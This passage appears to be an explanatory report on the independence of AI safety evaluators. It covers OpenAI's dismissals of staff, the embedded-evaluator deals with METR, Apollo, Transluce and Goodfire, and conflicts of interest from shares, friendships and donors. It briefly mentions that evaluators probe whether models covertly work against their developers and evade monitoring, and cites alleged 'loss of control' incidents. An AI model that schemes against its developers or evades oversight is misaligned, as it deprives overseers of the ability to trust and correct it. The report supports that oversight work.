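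OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, and a spokesperson said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

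Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may well break a confidentiality rule. Whatever their cause, the dismissals gave the remaining staff a reason to say less to outsiders, just as OpenAI was finalising contracts with the evaluators it had promised access.

### Evaluators move in

Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's, and on 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September the two companies and several others signed a voluntary accord at the White House that also called for independent auditors or evaluators.

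Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published its own standards the next day. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedding might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's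 business, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR's arrangement is much stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. The team has company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Its six members equal about a fifth of the staff McAleese counted at METR a year earlier. The update also stated that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate.

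According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR can publish without asking permission. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Anthropic compared the system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

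Only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

#### OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months, to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
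- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, meaning training by trial, error and reward, and expects to test the company's monitoring as well.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training.

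The terms vary a lot between groups. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked like contract work. He also repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire's owners want to stay independent.

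Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the staff's right to explain the limits of their work publicly as essential to the agreement.

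The terms of the three best-documented investigations compare as follows:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people, six days | Six people with office space | Six people, four months |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers in some depth | Much as between colleagues | An approved list; others only if OpenAI knows |
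| What the lab can cut | Almost anything not already public | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can say about cuts | Agreed wording, and whether anything important is missing | Whether they think the cut was justified | How the cut affects their conclusions |

Critics focused on the difference between these terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the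 evaluators' teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so critics in the press can have conflicts of interest too.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible groups, but should also say plainly that it had not kept Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

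Anthropic has come closer to what both companies promised, but the assessment could still be poor even if the agreement is good. METR has six people to work out what to examine among thousands of experiments. Apollo's team will not finish before about March 2027.

METR's work at Anthropic also addresses part of Habryka's complaint from 2023. If METR can see how Anthropic's leaders handle a dangerous model and report on it, outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on those leaders' character. They still have to trust METR, which needs the same leaders' permission to stay. The announcement does not oblige Anthropic to act on what METR finds.

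### Shares, friends and donors

METR holds no shares in Anthropic, but many people who work on AI safety have a financial interest in a lab. Others, like Holden Karnofsky, are married to someone who has one, or depend on donors who invested early in a lab. Any of these ties could make a critic go easy on a lab, though the suspicion that this happens is stronger than the evidence for it.

Shares are the clearest problem for a critic's independence, because their value falls if the critic is persuasive. Kokotajlo and Coxon both accepted an actual or expected financial loss to speak out. But an employee who stayed quiet to keep their shares would go unnoticed, so these two cases are weak evidence that shares don't silence others. OpenAI evidently thought the threat of losing shares would keep people quiet.

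The effect of friendship on critics' independence is harder to judge. Much of the field works in the same few buildings. Constellation hosts Berkeley nonprofits and also helps both San Francisco labs run their fellowships, so an evaluator might eat lunch with people whose employer they will later assess. Habryka said that influential people had asked him to remove posts critical of OpenAI, which suggests that the community sometimes protected a lab.

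Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, made one of the sharpest criticisms of the field. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts two years before the protest outside Anthropic, he compared the labs' origins to the three biggest oil companies all being founded by people very worried about climate change, and said anyone who saw that might think something was going wrong. Friends inside a lab can also be an evaluator's best sources. Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs over contacts with evaluators, and OpenAI's rules for Apollo now restrict such conversations. If a rule cut evaluators off from everyone they knew at a lab, they would look more independent but know less about the lab.

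#### Donors who own part of a lab

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Anthropic named him at the time but didn't disclose how much he invested. If he or his foundations still hold the stake, it will be worth far more now, and they would stand to lose a lot if governments stopped companies from building more powerful AI. In 2026 he gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to do that.

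Tallinn funds MIRI too, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By MIRI's published figures, Moskovitz and the fund supplied about 71% of the combined total from MIRI's 2025 fundraiser and the two large gifts that followed. The fund had also supported LessWrong before Habryka compared Anthropic's leaders to FTX's.

These gifts are strong evidence against the idea that donors with lab holdings only pay for friendly voices. They are weaker evidence that such donors have no influence at all:

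- MIRI wants every company to stop. An investor could support that more easily than a campaign against the one company he owns part of, because a halt for everyone would not hand the market to a competitor.
- A donor's record shows only whom he paid. It does not show which critics asked and got nothing, or never asked because they expected a refusal.
- MIRI's other large donor in 2026 was anonymous, so nobody outside can check that person's holdings.

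Dependence on a few donors is the bigger risk. Moskovitz's gift alone covers more than a year of MIRI's spending. He can't easily take the money back once MIRI has it, so MIRI can say what it likes for that year or so, but then it will need another gift, possibly from him.

Evaluators have the same problem and fewer ways round it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question was who would pay for their work and how it could become a viable business. Evaluators that labs pay, as Anthropic pays Accenture, need to keep a customer, while those funded by donors often rely on people who became rich from technology companies, and sometimes from the labs themselves. METR avoids depending on customers by refusing fees, but it took $400,000 of free computing from the company it was investigating because it could not have done the work otherwise.

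### Where the criticism went

Public criticism of the labs did not shrink as the field's jobs and prestige moved towards them. There had been less of it before the move than the contrast between Berkeley nonprofits and San Francisco companies suggests. In 2018 MIRI was avoiding outreach. By 2026 its president was speaking at a street protest, more than 1,100 employees had signed a letter and former staff were giving interviews.

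Part of the criticism has moved inside the San Francisco labs, where Berkeley evaluators now do some of their most important work on subjects they have agreed with the company. Their evaluations give the public better information about how models behave than it has ever had. But these evaluators mostly don't ask whether the company should be building the models, and leave that question to MIRI, the protesters and people like Coxon.

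The evaluators also have few ways to insist when a company says no, whereas governments can go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these accusations, but a court can order it to hand over records about its safeguards and its response to the attack, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.
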